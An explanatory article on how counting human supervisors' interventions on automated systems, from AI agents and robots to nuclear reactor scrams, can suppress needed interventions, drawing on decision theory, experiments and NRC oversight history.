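# When human supervisors of automated systems are judged by how often they intervene

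## What an intervention count is and how it changes the decision to step in

Many automated systems have a human supervisor who can stop or correct them. Operators at a nuclear plant can shut the reactor down by hand, the driver in a self-driving test car can take the wheel, and staff at a health insurer may review a computer's forecast of how long a patient will need care. An *intervention* is any act by which the supervisor stops, corrects or overrules the system. An *intervention count* is the number or rate of these acts, used to judge a person, a team, a company or a machine.

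The count usually starts out as a measure of the machine, on the assumption that the machine works better the less often people have to step in. But the count also depends on the supervisor, who decides when to step in and has a reason to do it less if they expect trouble over each intervention. *Suppression* is a fall in counted interventions caused by the supervisor's response to the count rather than by a better machine. It is hard to prove because machines do improve, so a falling count alone is not evidence of suppression, and direct evidence that a count changed somebody's behaviour is rare.

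*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) describes the supervisor's work as monitoring a system, detecting its failures, flagging inaccurate or risky outputs, and intervening or taking manual control when it malfunctions. Most of the time nothing is wrong, and it is difficult to recognize the rare exceptions from incomplete signs. A *needed intervention* prevents harm or a serious error, while an *unneeded intervention* turns out to have prevented nothing. A *missed intervention* is one the supervisor should have made but didn't, or made too late. An intervention count adds the needed and unneeded interventions together and usually leaves out the missed ones.

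### Why organisations count interventions

Interventions are easy to count because a system can log each time a human takes over. Judging whether a takeover was needed is harder, because it requires working out what would have happened without it. A missed intervention that ends harmlessly may leave no record at all.

Roboticists have long used measures of this kind, partly for economic reasons. The review *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020) lists "neglect tolerance", which some researchers define as operating time without user intervention, and "fan out", the number of similar robots one person can handle at once. Newer work on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, also treats the count as a safety matter. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists the "human intervention rate" alongside the rate of policy violations and calculates it as an average over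 tasks or as interventions per step.

Companies set targets for intervention counts. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, from the robot maker Figure, describes an 11-month trial in which the company's humanoid robots loaded sheet metal at a car plant in Spartanburg. Figure judged the robots on cycle time, placement accuracy and interventions, meaning the number of times a human had to pause or reset the robot. The goal was zero interventions per shift. That is a reasonable goal for a robot, but it would be a bad target if anyone held the pauses against the person supervising it, because it makes no allowance for a pause that prevented an accident.

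The intervention count carries information about how well a system works. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot-training method, HIL-SERL, in which people correct the robot often at first and less as its performance improves. Human effort can also distinguish systems that look alike on other measures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference that matters to anyone paying for the reviewers.

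### One number, two causes

An intervention count can fall because the machine has improved or because the supervisor has become slower to act. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, has examples of both from use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes the drop in interventions look like real improvement.

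Across all users, experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for those with around ten sessions. Experienced users also let it run without any manual approval in over 40% of sessions, about twice as often as newer users did. Anthropic's interpretation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. Newer users approve each action beforehand, which leaves them little to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. Someone comparing only interruption rates would conclude that newer users had a better agent.

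In a CSIRO experiment, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026, *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*) showed 27 people the same recorded runs of a simulated robot exploring four tunnel maps. Participants could step in once per run by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants, who gave the robot more time to free itself. Five is a small group, and the analysis seems to treat each person's four runs as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The robot's behaviour cannot explain them, though, because everyone saw the same runs. In ordinary work, without the limit of one intervention per run, the people who stepped in earlier would presumably also have stepped in more often, including at times when the robot would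 have recovered alone.

Such people differ in their *intervention threshold*, which is how likely harm must seem before they step in. When software raises the alarm, engineers can publish its threshold. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a robotics review, warns that intervention measures are highly sensitive to this setting and recommends that researchers report the detector's specification beside them. A human supervisor has no such setting to publish, and their threshold can change without anyone, including the supervisor, noticing.

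### Four forms of suppression

A supervisor can see a worrying sign and choose not to intervene. Usually nothing goes wrong, because most worrying signs are false alarms, so experience seems to confirm that holding back is safe.

Delay has a similar effect. While the supervisor waits for unmistakable signs of trouble, some situations resolve themselves and are not counted. In the rest, the supervisor intervenes with less time left for the intervention to work.

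A supervisor can also step in promptly but keep the event out of the figures, by not recording it or by relabelling it as something that doesn't count, such as a planned stop. The supervisor, or more often the employer, can also choose easier conditions, such as quieter roads, better weather or simpler tasks, so that the supervisor seldom has to decide whether to step in.

Withholding or delaying an intervention puts people at risk immediately. An unrecorded intervention still deals with the hazard, but engineers don't get the report they could have used to fix the fault. Operating the machine in easier conditions may even make the day's work safer, but it creates danger later if someone relies on the low count when sending the machine into harder conditions.

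### The threshold for stepping in

A little algebra shows how a penalty on interventions leads supervisors to withhold or delay them. Suppose a supervisor judges that a situation will end in harm with probability *p* unless someone steps in. Let *h* be the size of that harm, *c* the cost of an unneeded intervention (a stopped production line, say) and *k* the penalty the supervisor suffers for every counted intervention, needed or not. The penalty might be a lost bonus, an awkward interview or a mark on a record.

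Doing nothing costs *ph* on average. Stepping in costs *k* for certain, plus *c* in those cases, a share 1 − *p* of the total, where there was nothing to prevent. Stepping in is therefore the cheaper choice when

*k* + (1 − *p*)*c* < *ph*, which rearranges to *p* > (*c* + *k*) / (*h* + *c*).

The right-hand side is the intervention threshold. With no penalty, it is *c*/(*h* + *c*), which is low when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. The threshold rises with *k*. When *k* reaches *h*, the threshold is 1, and from then on a supervisor gains nothing by stepping in, even if certain that harm is coming.

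The derivation assumes that an intervention always works and that *k* is the supervisor's only loss from a needed one. The result is standard except for one added term. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the general calculation, with separate payoffs for a correct detection, a miss, a false alarm and a correct decision to do nothing. A penalty on every intervention lowers the payoffs for a correct detection and a false alarm by the same amount.

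In the supervisor's decision, *h* is only the share of the harm that the supervisor personally bears, whether as injury, blame, loss of work or distress at hurting someone. A test driver sits in the car that may crash, whereas a remote assistant helps a driverless vehicle from a distance. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes the same effect for equipment, noting that workers paid by the piece may abuse machines that belong to someone else, while people who own the machines may treat them too cautiously. A penalty that is trivial compared with the total harm of an accident can be large compared with the supervisor's share.

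The formula also helps explain unrecorded interventions. If the trouble of hiding an intervention and the risk of discovery together amount to less than *k*, a self-interested supervisor will step in and hide it. This smaller amount replaces *k* in the threshold, so the supervisor steps in more readily. Lax record-keeping can therefore limit the immediate danger, but it makes the intervention data unreliable.

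### A worked example

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, relates the threshold to the numbers of interventions and misses. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to human oversight, where the supervisor looks for cues that separate a real problem from ordinary noise. In the theory, sensitivity, written *d'*, is the supervisor's ability to tell hazardous situations from safe ones. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it, for the simplest version of the theory, as the distance between the averages of two bell curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the supervisor acts.

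In a hypothetical set of 10,000 situations, 100 (1%) are hazardous and 9,900 are safe. Evidence scores average 0 in safe situations and 2.5 in hazardous ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, so *d'* is 2.5. In this example, *h* is 100 and *c* is 1.

Without a penalty, the supervisor should intervene once the probability of harm passes 1/101, or about 1%. Given how rare hazards are, that corresponds to an evidence score of about 1.25. The supervisor then intervenes unnecessarily in 10.6% of safe situations, or 1,053 times, and correctly in 89.5% of hazardous ones, or about 90 times, missing the other 10 hazards. With a penalty of 5 per intervention, the threshold rises to 6/101, or 5.9%, which corresponds to a score of about 1.98. The supervisor then intervenes in only 2.4% of safe situations and 70% of hazardous ones.

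| Penalty *k* | Threshold | Unneeded interventions | Needed interventions | Count | Missed hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1,053 | 90 | 1,143 | 10 |
| 5 | 5.9% | 234 | 70 | 304 | 30 |
| 10 | 10.9% | 122 | 60 | 182 | 40 |
| 20 | 20.8% | 53 | 48 | 101 | 52 |
| 100 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

So a penalty one-twentieth the size of the harm from a miss cuts the count by almost three quarters and triples the number of missed hazards. Excluding the penalty, the combined harm from misses and unneeded interventions rises from about 2,100 to about 3,300. A manager might not notice either increase, because the count has fallen and the share of interventions that proved to be needed has risen from 8% to 23%, which looks like better judgement.

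A safer machine could have produced nearly the same count. Suppose that only 20 of the 10,000 situations were hazardous, and that the supervisor knew this and faced no penalty. The supervisor would then step in about 306 times and miss about five hazards, whereas the penalised supervisor of the original machine steps in 304 times and misses 30.

If the supervisor bears only a tenth of the harm, *h* drops to 10, while everyone else could still lose 100. The same penalty of 5 then puts the threshold at 55%, and the supervisor does not intervene in about 75 of the 100 hazards.

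Real supervisors will not follow these figures closely. Lynn and colleagues report that people in signal detection experiments do not easily adapt their criterion to the payoffs. The example shows the direction of the effect, but its size in any real workplace has to be measured, which is why laboratory tests of the prediction are useful.

### Goodhart's law and the unmeasured part of the job

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the worked example, fewer interventions go with fewer hazards as long as supervisors have nothing at stake in the count. With a penalty in place, the count drops just as far even though all 100 hazards are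 still there.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 paper explains why an employer might do better not to reward workers on a measure, even a perfectly good one. Its opening example is the plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and clear expression, which the tests did not capture, to concentrate on the basic skills that the tests measured.

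In the formal version, a homeowner hires a contractor who divides attention between something the homeowner can measure, such as finishing on time, and something the homeowner cannot, such as care over details. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Under a fixed wage, the contractor then has no reason to favour either part of the job and will divide the time as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the contractor to give all of their attention to punctuality, and the job is worthless if the unmeasured part gets none. The best contract of the kind Holmstrom and Milgrom consider therefore pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor does not mind financial risk.

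For a supervisor, the measured part of the job is uninterrupted running and the unmeasured part is catching hazards. The paper's model fits this job imperfectly, because a supervisor who bears some of the harm will not stop catching hazards for a tiny bonus. The threshold formula instead predicts a gradual decline in that effort. A more general result in the same paper applies better. The case for rewarding one activity weakens as the activities that compete with it for attention become harder to measure. An intervention count should therefore do less damage where the employer can also measure missed hazards, for example with planted tests (artificial faults slipped into real work).

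### Automation bias and fatigue

A supervisor may also step in less often because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output too readily. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. In the formula, automation bias lowers the probability of harm that the supervisor perceives. A penalty for intervening instead raises the threshold that this probability has to pass, so a supervisor may see a hazard and still hold back.

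A supervisor who is penalised for intervening and one who underestimates the hazard rate can leave identical records. Suppose the supervisor in the worked example faces no penalty but believes that hazards occur once in 626 situations, when the true rate is once in 100. That supervisor will make exactly the same interventions and misses as one who knows the true rate and faces a penalty of 5. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as what the supervisors say, who suffered consequences for stepping in, and whether behaviour changed when the penalty was introduced.

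The distinction affects what an employer or a legislator should do. The EU's AI Act names automation bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that Article 14 makes providers of high-risk AI systems responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of it, while Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems to assign overseers with the necessary skills. Awareness of bias will not help someone who has noticed a problem but worries that intervening will hurt their monthly figures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* addresses this worry with a separate requirement, which it calls authority, that overriding the system must not harm the career of an overseer judged on throughput.

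Fatigue is a separate factor. People who watch for rare events detect fewer of them as time goes on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that detections may fall because the watcher has become worse at telling signal from noise, in which case false alarms rise, or because the watcher has started to demand more evidence, in which case false alarms fall too. An employer who knows which interventions were unneeded can use this difference as a rough check on why interventions fell, because a penalty ought to reduce both needed and unneeded ones.

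The check has limits. Watchers can become stricter over a long shift even without a penalty, and one who has stopped looking at the screen will make neither kind of intervention. Skinner and Giesbrecht add that where false alarms are close to zero from the start, they have no room to fall, so the two explanations cannot be separated. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures, how often people are right and how often they agree with the AI, also fail to reveal a shift in the evidence people demand.

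### When discouraging intervention is right

Some interventions are wasteful and some do harm, so an employer can reasonably want fewer of them. In the CSIRO experiment, Jiang and colleagues ran the simulation forward from each intervention to measure how much of the tunnel the robot then explored. Experienced and intermediate participants did better than the robot alone. Novices as a group did not differ significantly from it, and some of their interventions made the result worse, although they rated their confidence as highly as the experts did. On one of the four maps, the robot did better alone than with human help.

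*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) uses "under-trust" to mean trusting a system less than its actual reliability warrants. According to the paper, under-trust leads to unnecessary effort spent on control, extra workload, and worse performance by people and machine together. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) raises a broader objection to intervening. Developers build many AI systems precisely to make better decisions than human experts, so it is not obvious that a human who overrules one improves the decision. The same paper finds that research on human oversight has mixed results, including documented cases of operators catching a machine's errors.

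The threshold formula allows for this view. A supervisor may fear blame so much that a miss feels like a loss of 1,000, when the real harm is 100. With the other figures from the worked example unchanged, that supervisor steps in almost 3,800 times, misses only one or two hazards, and has a combined loss of about 3,800, compared with 2,100 at the ideal threshold. A penalty of about 9 per intervention would restore the ideal threshold. A penalty can also be justified when unneeded interventions greatly inconvenience other people but not the supervisor, as when one person's caution delays a full train.

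But to set such a penalty, the employer has to know that supervisors step in too readily without it, and by how much. The count cannot show this, because three hundred interventions may be far too many with one machine and dangerously few with another. Penalising only the interventions that prove unneeded does not help much. The threshold then becomes (*c* + *k*) / (*h* + *c* + *k*), which never reaches 1, so a supervisor who is certain of harm will always act. But at a penalty of 5 the threshold is 5.7%, compared with 5.9% when every intervention counts. The difference is small because, when deciding, supervisors do not know whether an intervention will prove needed, and when hazards are rare it probably will not.

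## Experiments on rewards and accountability in monitoring tasks

The threshold formula predicts that supervisors will intervene less if they are penalized for each intervention. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by penalizing people for every intervention, needed or not. The closest experiments vary what people are held accountable for, the penalties for their errors, or what an employer can see of their work.

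Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, varied what participants were accountable for in a simulated flight task with a computerised aid. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. They made fewer errors of omission, in which the person misses a problem that the aid failed to flag, and fewer errors of commission, in which the person follows the aid's advice despite better evidence against it.

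When nobody is accountable, people often miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and follow its advice when it is wrong. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could fail and that the instruments could not. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. The aid still raised the overall number of correct responses from about 84 to 89.

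Professional pilots reacted differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of computerised aircraft through scenarios with similar traps and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. It may have added little because pilots already answer for their flying every working day. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but that comparison came after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be more willing to say they feel accountable.

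Accountability did help in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, where 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable. In all these studies people answered for their performance, so a missed intervention could count against them as much as an unneeded one. That is rarely the case when supervisors are judged by how often they intervene.

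### Changing what an error costs

Signal detection experiments come closer to the formula, because they can make one kind of error more expensive than the other. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the best response to such a change. Measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves, the ideal criterion is

*c*ₒₚₜ = ln *β* / *d'*.

For a supervisor, *β* is the ratio of safe to hazardous situations, multiplied by the loss from wrongly intervening and divided by the loss from wrongly doing nothing. Because *d'* is in the denominator, a penalty should move the criterion furthest where hazards are hardest to recognise. In the earlier worked example, a penalty of 5 tripled the misses. If *d'* were 1 instead of 2.5, the same penalty would raise them from about 30 to 91 in every 100 hazards.

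*Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* tested about 210 people in each of two conditions that varied rewards. Participants' decision criteria clearly shifted in the predicted direction, but stayed less extreme than the criteria that would have earned the most.

Stronger consequences do not seem to prevent this. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* used a memory task in which one kind of error was critical, so participants with little evidence should have given the safer answer. They made critical errors at average rates of at least 25%, even when a message reprimanded them after each one. Performance was similar in a second experiment, where critical errors cost participants their own money. In a third, participants had nothing to remember, but most still relied partly on impressions they knew were useless.

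A penalty would still suppress interventions, though less strongly, when supervisors adjust their criterion only partway. If the supervisor in the worked example moves only halfway towards the criterion that a penalty of 5 would justify, the number of interventions still falls by almost half and misses nearly double.

### Sports officials and public reversals

The same kind of shift has appeared among professionals at work. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied tennis officials before and after 2006, when tournaments began to let players challenge calls and have the Hawk-Eye camera system settle them. An "out" call resembles an intervention because it stops play. If Hawk-Eye shows the ball was in, the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and that decision can start another argument. A wrong "in" call during a rally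 is easier to correct because the reversal settles who won the point.

The comparison covers 109 matches without the challenge system and 589 with it. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of wrong "in" calls was 8.6 percentage points higher with the system. Among balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of wrong "out" calls was 4.1 points lower. Officials had become less willing to stop play. This change was not visible in the overall error rate for balls within 100 mm of the line, which was 1.1 points lower with the system, a difference that could be chance.

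Tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random, and the estimates become less precise when Almog and colleagues compare only events that they observed both with and without it. But officials also shifted their calls within a match after a reversal, which differences between tournaments cannot explain. Hawk-Eye data played no part in the officials' formal evaluations for the first couple of years, so public reversal alone seems to have been enough to change their calls. Their situation only partly resembles that of supervisors judged by how often they intervene, since the officials were not supervising a machine and only their wrong calls could be reversed.

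Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, followed baseball umpires in the first season in which Major League players could challenge ball and strike calls. Players made 8,447 challenges in 1,974 games, and the automated system overturned 53.6% of the challenged calls. After a correction, umpires adjusted their next decisions near the same edge of the strike zone, but the change did not consistently last into the next game. A monthly count of a supervisor's interventions would presumably have a longer effect, because it renews the pressure each month.

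### Paying people to follow or overrule an AI

Research on alarms separates compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) from reliance (doing nothing while it is silent). *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* measures both as shifts from the criterion that people use without the alarm. These measures could be used to test for suppression, since a penalty on interventions should reduce compliance and increase reliance. One experiment by Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, had a suitable task. Sixty students used a binary cue to help judge whether a rectangle came from a longer or a shorter set. But the experiment varied how well they could tell the sets apart, and each student received 40 shekels (about $12) for taking part.

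Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) varied the pay in *When Thinking Pays Off*. They gave 180 people recruited online five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, a person could accept an AI's answer or solve it alone. The comparison group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus another 3 if they had solved the image themselves. A third group also earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus for solving the image themselves, but only where the AI's answer was uncertain.

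The comparison group accepted the AI's answer without trying the image 50.5% of the time. That rate fell to 13.0% with the bonus on every image and 19.9% with the targeted bonus. Accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3% in the comparison group, 63.2% with the bonus on every image and 65.3% with the targeted bonus. Holstein and colleagues report these accuracy differences as highly significant, but they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to distinguish from chance with groups of 60 people. The fall in acceptance is more than ten times as large on the same scale.

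Some participants also only pretended to work independently. In the group with a bonus on every image, people chose to solve the image and then gave the AI's answer 45.4% of the time, compared with 17.3% in the comparison group. Some would have reached that answer anyway, but participants also wrote that they had done it to collect the bonus. The reward for working independently therefore inflated the record of independent work, and a penalty for intervening would give people a reason to understate it.

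Paying for accuracy has had weaker effects. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that a bonus for accurate judgements did not make human raters more accurate overall, with or without AI help, although they seemed to improve on harder items. The results probably differ from those of the previous experiment because people can choose to solve more images alone but cannot simply choose to be right more often. Supervisors can likewise lower their intervention count at will.

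The experiment closest to judging supervisors by how often they intervene showed an evaluator how often each worker had followed an AI. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to categorise 50 blurred images each. For each image, the workers chose an answer, saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could then switch to it. The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would get a second one at double the rate, based partly on a personnel specialist's score. The specialist saw only accuracy for some workers, but for others also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task.

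Workers whose switching was visible switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for other workers, and were less accurate (76.4% versus 79.1%). They were no better at choosing when to switch. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their strong records did not bring their switching rate back up.

Their worry had some basis. When Almog later asked rehired workers to rate other workers' profiles, they penalized three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on picking an accurate partner. Displaying a count may therefore change what people do even if the employer tells everyone to ignore it.

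This experiment counted how often workers followed the AI, not how often they intervened, and showing the count made them overrule the AI more. That doesn't imply that showing a count of interventions would make people intervene less. The workers were afraid of seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement, and overruling a machine may look like confidence, so a visible intervention count with no penalty attached could even encourage intervention.

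### Overrides in shops and courts

Outside the laboratory, the clothing company Zara recorded how often its managers overrode software that recommended prices for clearance sales. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that the software had raised revenue by 5.8% in a two-country pilot. Managers' pay rose with the revenue they generated, so they had a financial reason to follow good advice. In the autumn and winter campaign of 2010, managers for countries where Zara owned the shops accepted 61.0% of the recommendations, while managers of franchises accepted 46.4%.

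Many overrides followed an old habit of cutting prices to clear stock. Managers departed from the recommended price more often when the stock would take longer to sell. The software, however, was maximising revenue, which sometimes meant leaving goods unsold. In 2011, Zara added a measure of revenue to the screen, but this had no significant effect on acceptance of the recommended prices. A year later it added the manager's own figure from the previous year for comparison. Acceptance among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own shops.

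The trial was not randomised, and the managers in the comparison group had helped to improve the software. Acceptance rose most among the franchise managers who had accepted least and fell among those who had accepted most, but chance variation would produce some of this pattern. Still, managers seem to have changed how often they overrode the software because they could better judge their results, without anyone penalising them for overrides.

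Blame can discourage overriding as well. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. Albright finds the results consistent with judges being blamed less for mistakes when they follow a recommendation. A judge who overrules the algorithm loses that protection, which acts much like a penalty for intervening.

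Fewer overrides might have improved bail decisions in another court system. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimate that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. But a flat penalty for overriding would have been crude, because it would also have discouraged the judges whose overrides did no damage.

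### Small payments and real careers

The stakes in these experiments were small, such as a few pence or the chance of another $20 job. The results may still tell us something about people with careers to lose, because the threshold formula depends only on proportions. If the penalty, the harm and the loss from an unneeded intervention all become ten times larger, the threshold does not change. Small stakes also changed behaviour in several of the experiments. In the Upwork study, moving from the lowest tenth of scores to the highest raised a worker's chance of the second job only from 22% to 40%, although the workers did not know the exact odds. Almog also reports a companion experiment in which people followed the AI less when others could see them do so, even though those observers' opinions had no effect on their pay.

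Laboratory experiments cannot reproduce the relative size of the rewards and penalties in a real job. A participant who mislabels an image injures nobody, whereas a supervisor who misses a hazard may face guilt, prosecution or physical injury, all of which are reasons to intervene. The penalty for intervening may be a lost promotion or a lost job. These penalties are larger than any in an experiment, but they are also less certain and come later. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of how researchers pay participants in studies of human-AI decisions, covers only crowd workers, whose main incentive is money. Employees also care about their standing with colleagues and managers, and the pilots' indifference to imposed accountability is a reason not to treat students as stand-ins for trained staff.

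Skitka's students also spent little more than an hour on the flight task itself, and the aid failed on 12 of 100 events, whereas someone who supervises a reliable machine may wait months for a needed intervention. In the meantime, that person sees colleagues praised or questioned over their figures. These experiments give reason to expect that a penalty on interventions would raise the threshold for intervening, but an employer cannot use them to estimate by how much.

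## Manual reactor shutdowns counted against US nuclear plants

When an operator shuts down an American nuclear reactor by hand in response to a problem, the shutdown usually counts toward a score that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, uses to help decide how closely to watch the plant. In 2000 the industry warned that counting these shutdowns could make operators hesitate to perform them. The NRC considered the warning for two years and kept the score as it was, without establishing whether operators hesitate.

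A *scram* is the sudden shutdown of a reactor, usually by rapidly inserting the control rods that stop the chain reaction. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* explains that a scram can be triggered automatically or manually by the operator. Only a manual scram is an intervention, because an automatic one involves no human decision, but the NRC's indicator adds the two together.

### What one more scram does to a plant's score

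A reactor is critical while its chain reaction sustains itself. The indicator gives the number of unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours, which is about a year of operation at 80% availability. The calculation covers the last four quarters:

score = (unplanned scrams × 7,000) / critical hours.

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, publishes the guide that plants follow when they report the data. In one example in NEI (2013), a reactor has three scrams in 8,592 critical hours, for a score of 2.4. One more manual shutdown would have raised the score to 3.3. Above 3.0, a reactor's rating changes from green to white and the NRC may increase its oversight. Above 6.0, the rating is yellow and the NRC has to act. Above 25.0, it is red, meaning unacceptable performance.

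According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), the agency set the 3.0 threshold at a value that about 95% of plants had stayed within. It used risk models to set the two higher thresholds at the scram rates that would raise a reactor's yearly chance of core damage by about one in 100,000 and one in 10,000.

The penalty for a manual scram depends on how many scrams the reactor has already had. For a reactor that runs most of the year, the first three scrams leave the rating green and the fourth turns it white. The company that owns the plant then faces extra inspections. An operator would be affected only through managers who cared about the rating.

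### The industry's warning

The NRC planned to introduce the indicator on 2 April 2000, as part of a new system of oversight. On 13 March, NEI wrote to ask the NRC to leave out manual scrams, so that operators would not be discouraged from shutting a reactor down. All five commissioners nevertheless voted to introduce the indicator with manual scrams included and have the staff review the matter afterwards. Their comments are in the NRC's *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (2000).

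Chairman Meserve noted that plant owners and other participants had discussed manual scrams at length while the indicators were being developed, and had not thought the disincentive was meaningful. NEI's representative had not mentioned the disincentive at a public meeting a few days before the letter. Meserve was reluctant to change the indicator just before it was introduced, partly because the thresholds would have needed adjusting too, but he asked for a quick review.

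Commissioner Merrifield had been asking about manual scrams for a year, including on visits to nuclear plants, and none of the managers he met had raised a concern that counting them might discourage operators from shutting down a reactor. This is some evidence against the concern, but a manager who shared it would have had to tell a regulator that the plant's operators might put a score before safety. Operators asked in confidence would have been better sources. NEI also had an interest in the outcome, since leaving out manual scrams would have improved its members' scores. The NRC's accounts of the warning describe a possible effect on operators and mention no case in which one had held back from a shutdown.

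Commissioner Diaz was more sympathetic to the warning. He had argued for several years that the NRC should take care "not to unduly restrict operators' safety actions" by just counting manual scrams. He wanted the agency to focus on why operators shut reactors down, and its staff to remind plant owners that they were responsible for safety actions whatever the indicators showed.

Supporters of counting both kinds of scram argued that both happen because something has gone wrong in the plant. Merrifield recalled that the NRC's staff, NEI and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, had all agreed a year earlier that manual and automatic scrams do not differ in risk.

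Counting both manual and automatic scrams also weakens the deterrent to shutting down by hand, because an operator who waits may get an automatic scram, which counts the same. If the operator puts the chance of an automatic scram at 90%, shutting down by hand adds only a tenth of a scram to the count on average. The deterrent could matter more when trouble develops slowly and the plant might recover without a shutdown. The NRC's *Archived FAQs*, a collection of rulings on what counts, describes a slower problem of this kind at the Quad Cities plant. A relief valve was open with the reactor at full power, and the operators could not close it. They scrammed the reactor as the temperature rose in the pool that absorbs the steam.

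### The pilot of a replacement

In October 2000 the NRC began a six-month trial of a replacement indicator at 21 reactors whose owners had volunteered. The NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000) defines the indicator, "unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 critical hours". The measure counted any unplanned shutdown in response to abnormal conditions that took the reactor from criticality to a shutdown state within 15 minutes. The definition avoided the word "scram" and did not mention manual action. But a scram takes much less than 15 minutes, so most manual scrams would still have counted.

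The two indicators recorded the same eight scrams during the trial. NRC (2002) reports that the staff also reviewed all 92 scrams that the industry had reported for 2000 and found 13 that the replacement indicator would probably have missed. A simple clarification of the wording would have included six of them, but the working group of NRC and industry representatives could not find a simple clarification that would include the other seven.

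The NRC concluded that the replacement did nothing to resolve the concern about hesitant operators and would probably make unintended consequences more likely. It did not explain the second point, but the 15-minute limit suggests that operators could have kept a shutdown out of the figures by carrying it out more slowly. In March 2002 the NRC announced that it would keep the original indicator.

The trial could not have shown whether operators hesitate. The NRC continued to rate the volunteers on the old indicator and applied no thresholds to the new one, so their operators had the same reason as before to avoid a manual scram. Neither indicator could count a missed intervention that ended without a scram. Even if the incentives had changed, eight scrams would have been too few to reveal an effect, because chance could easily move that number by three in either direction. A better test would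 have measured whether and how quickly operators acted in situations that called for a manual scram, either in the plant or in a training simulator.

### Which manual scrams count

The rulings show that the indicator can penalise plants for taking precautions. In a case from 2001, operators were reducing power for a planned refuelling and planned to scram the reactor manually at 25% power, as their shutdown procedure specified. At 28%, a report from the field led them to expect an equipment failure, and they scrammed the reactor at once. The fault turned out to be minor. The NRC ruled that the scram counted because it came before power had fallen to 25%, the level at which it would have been part of a normal shutdown.

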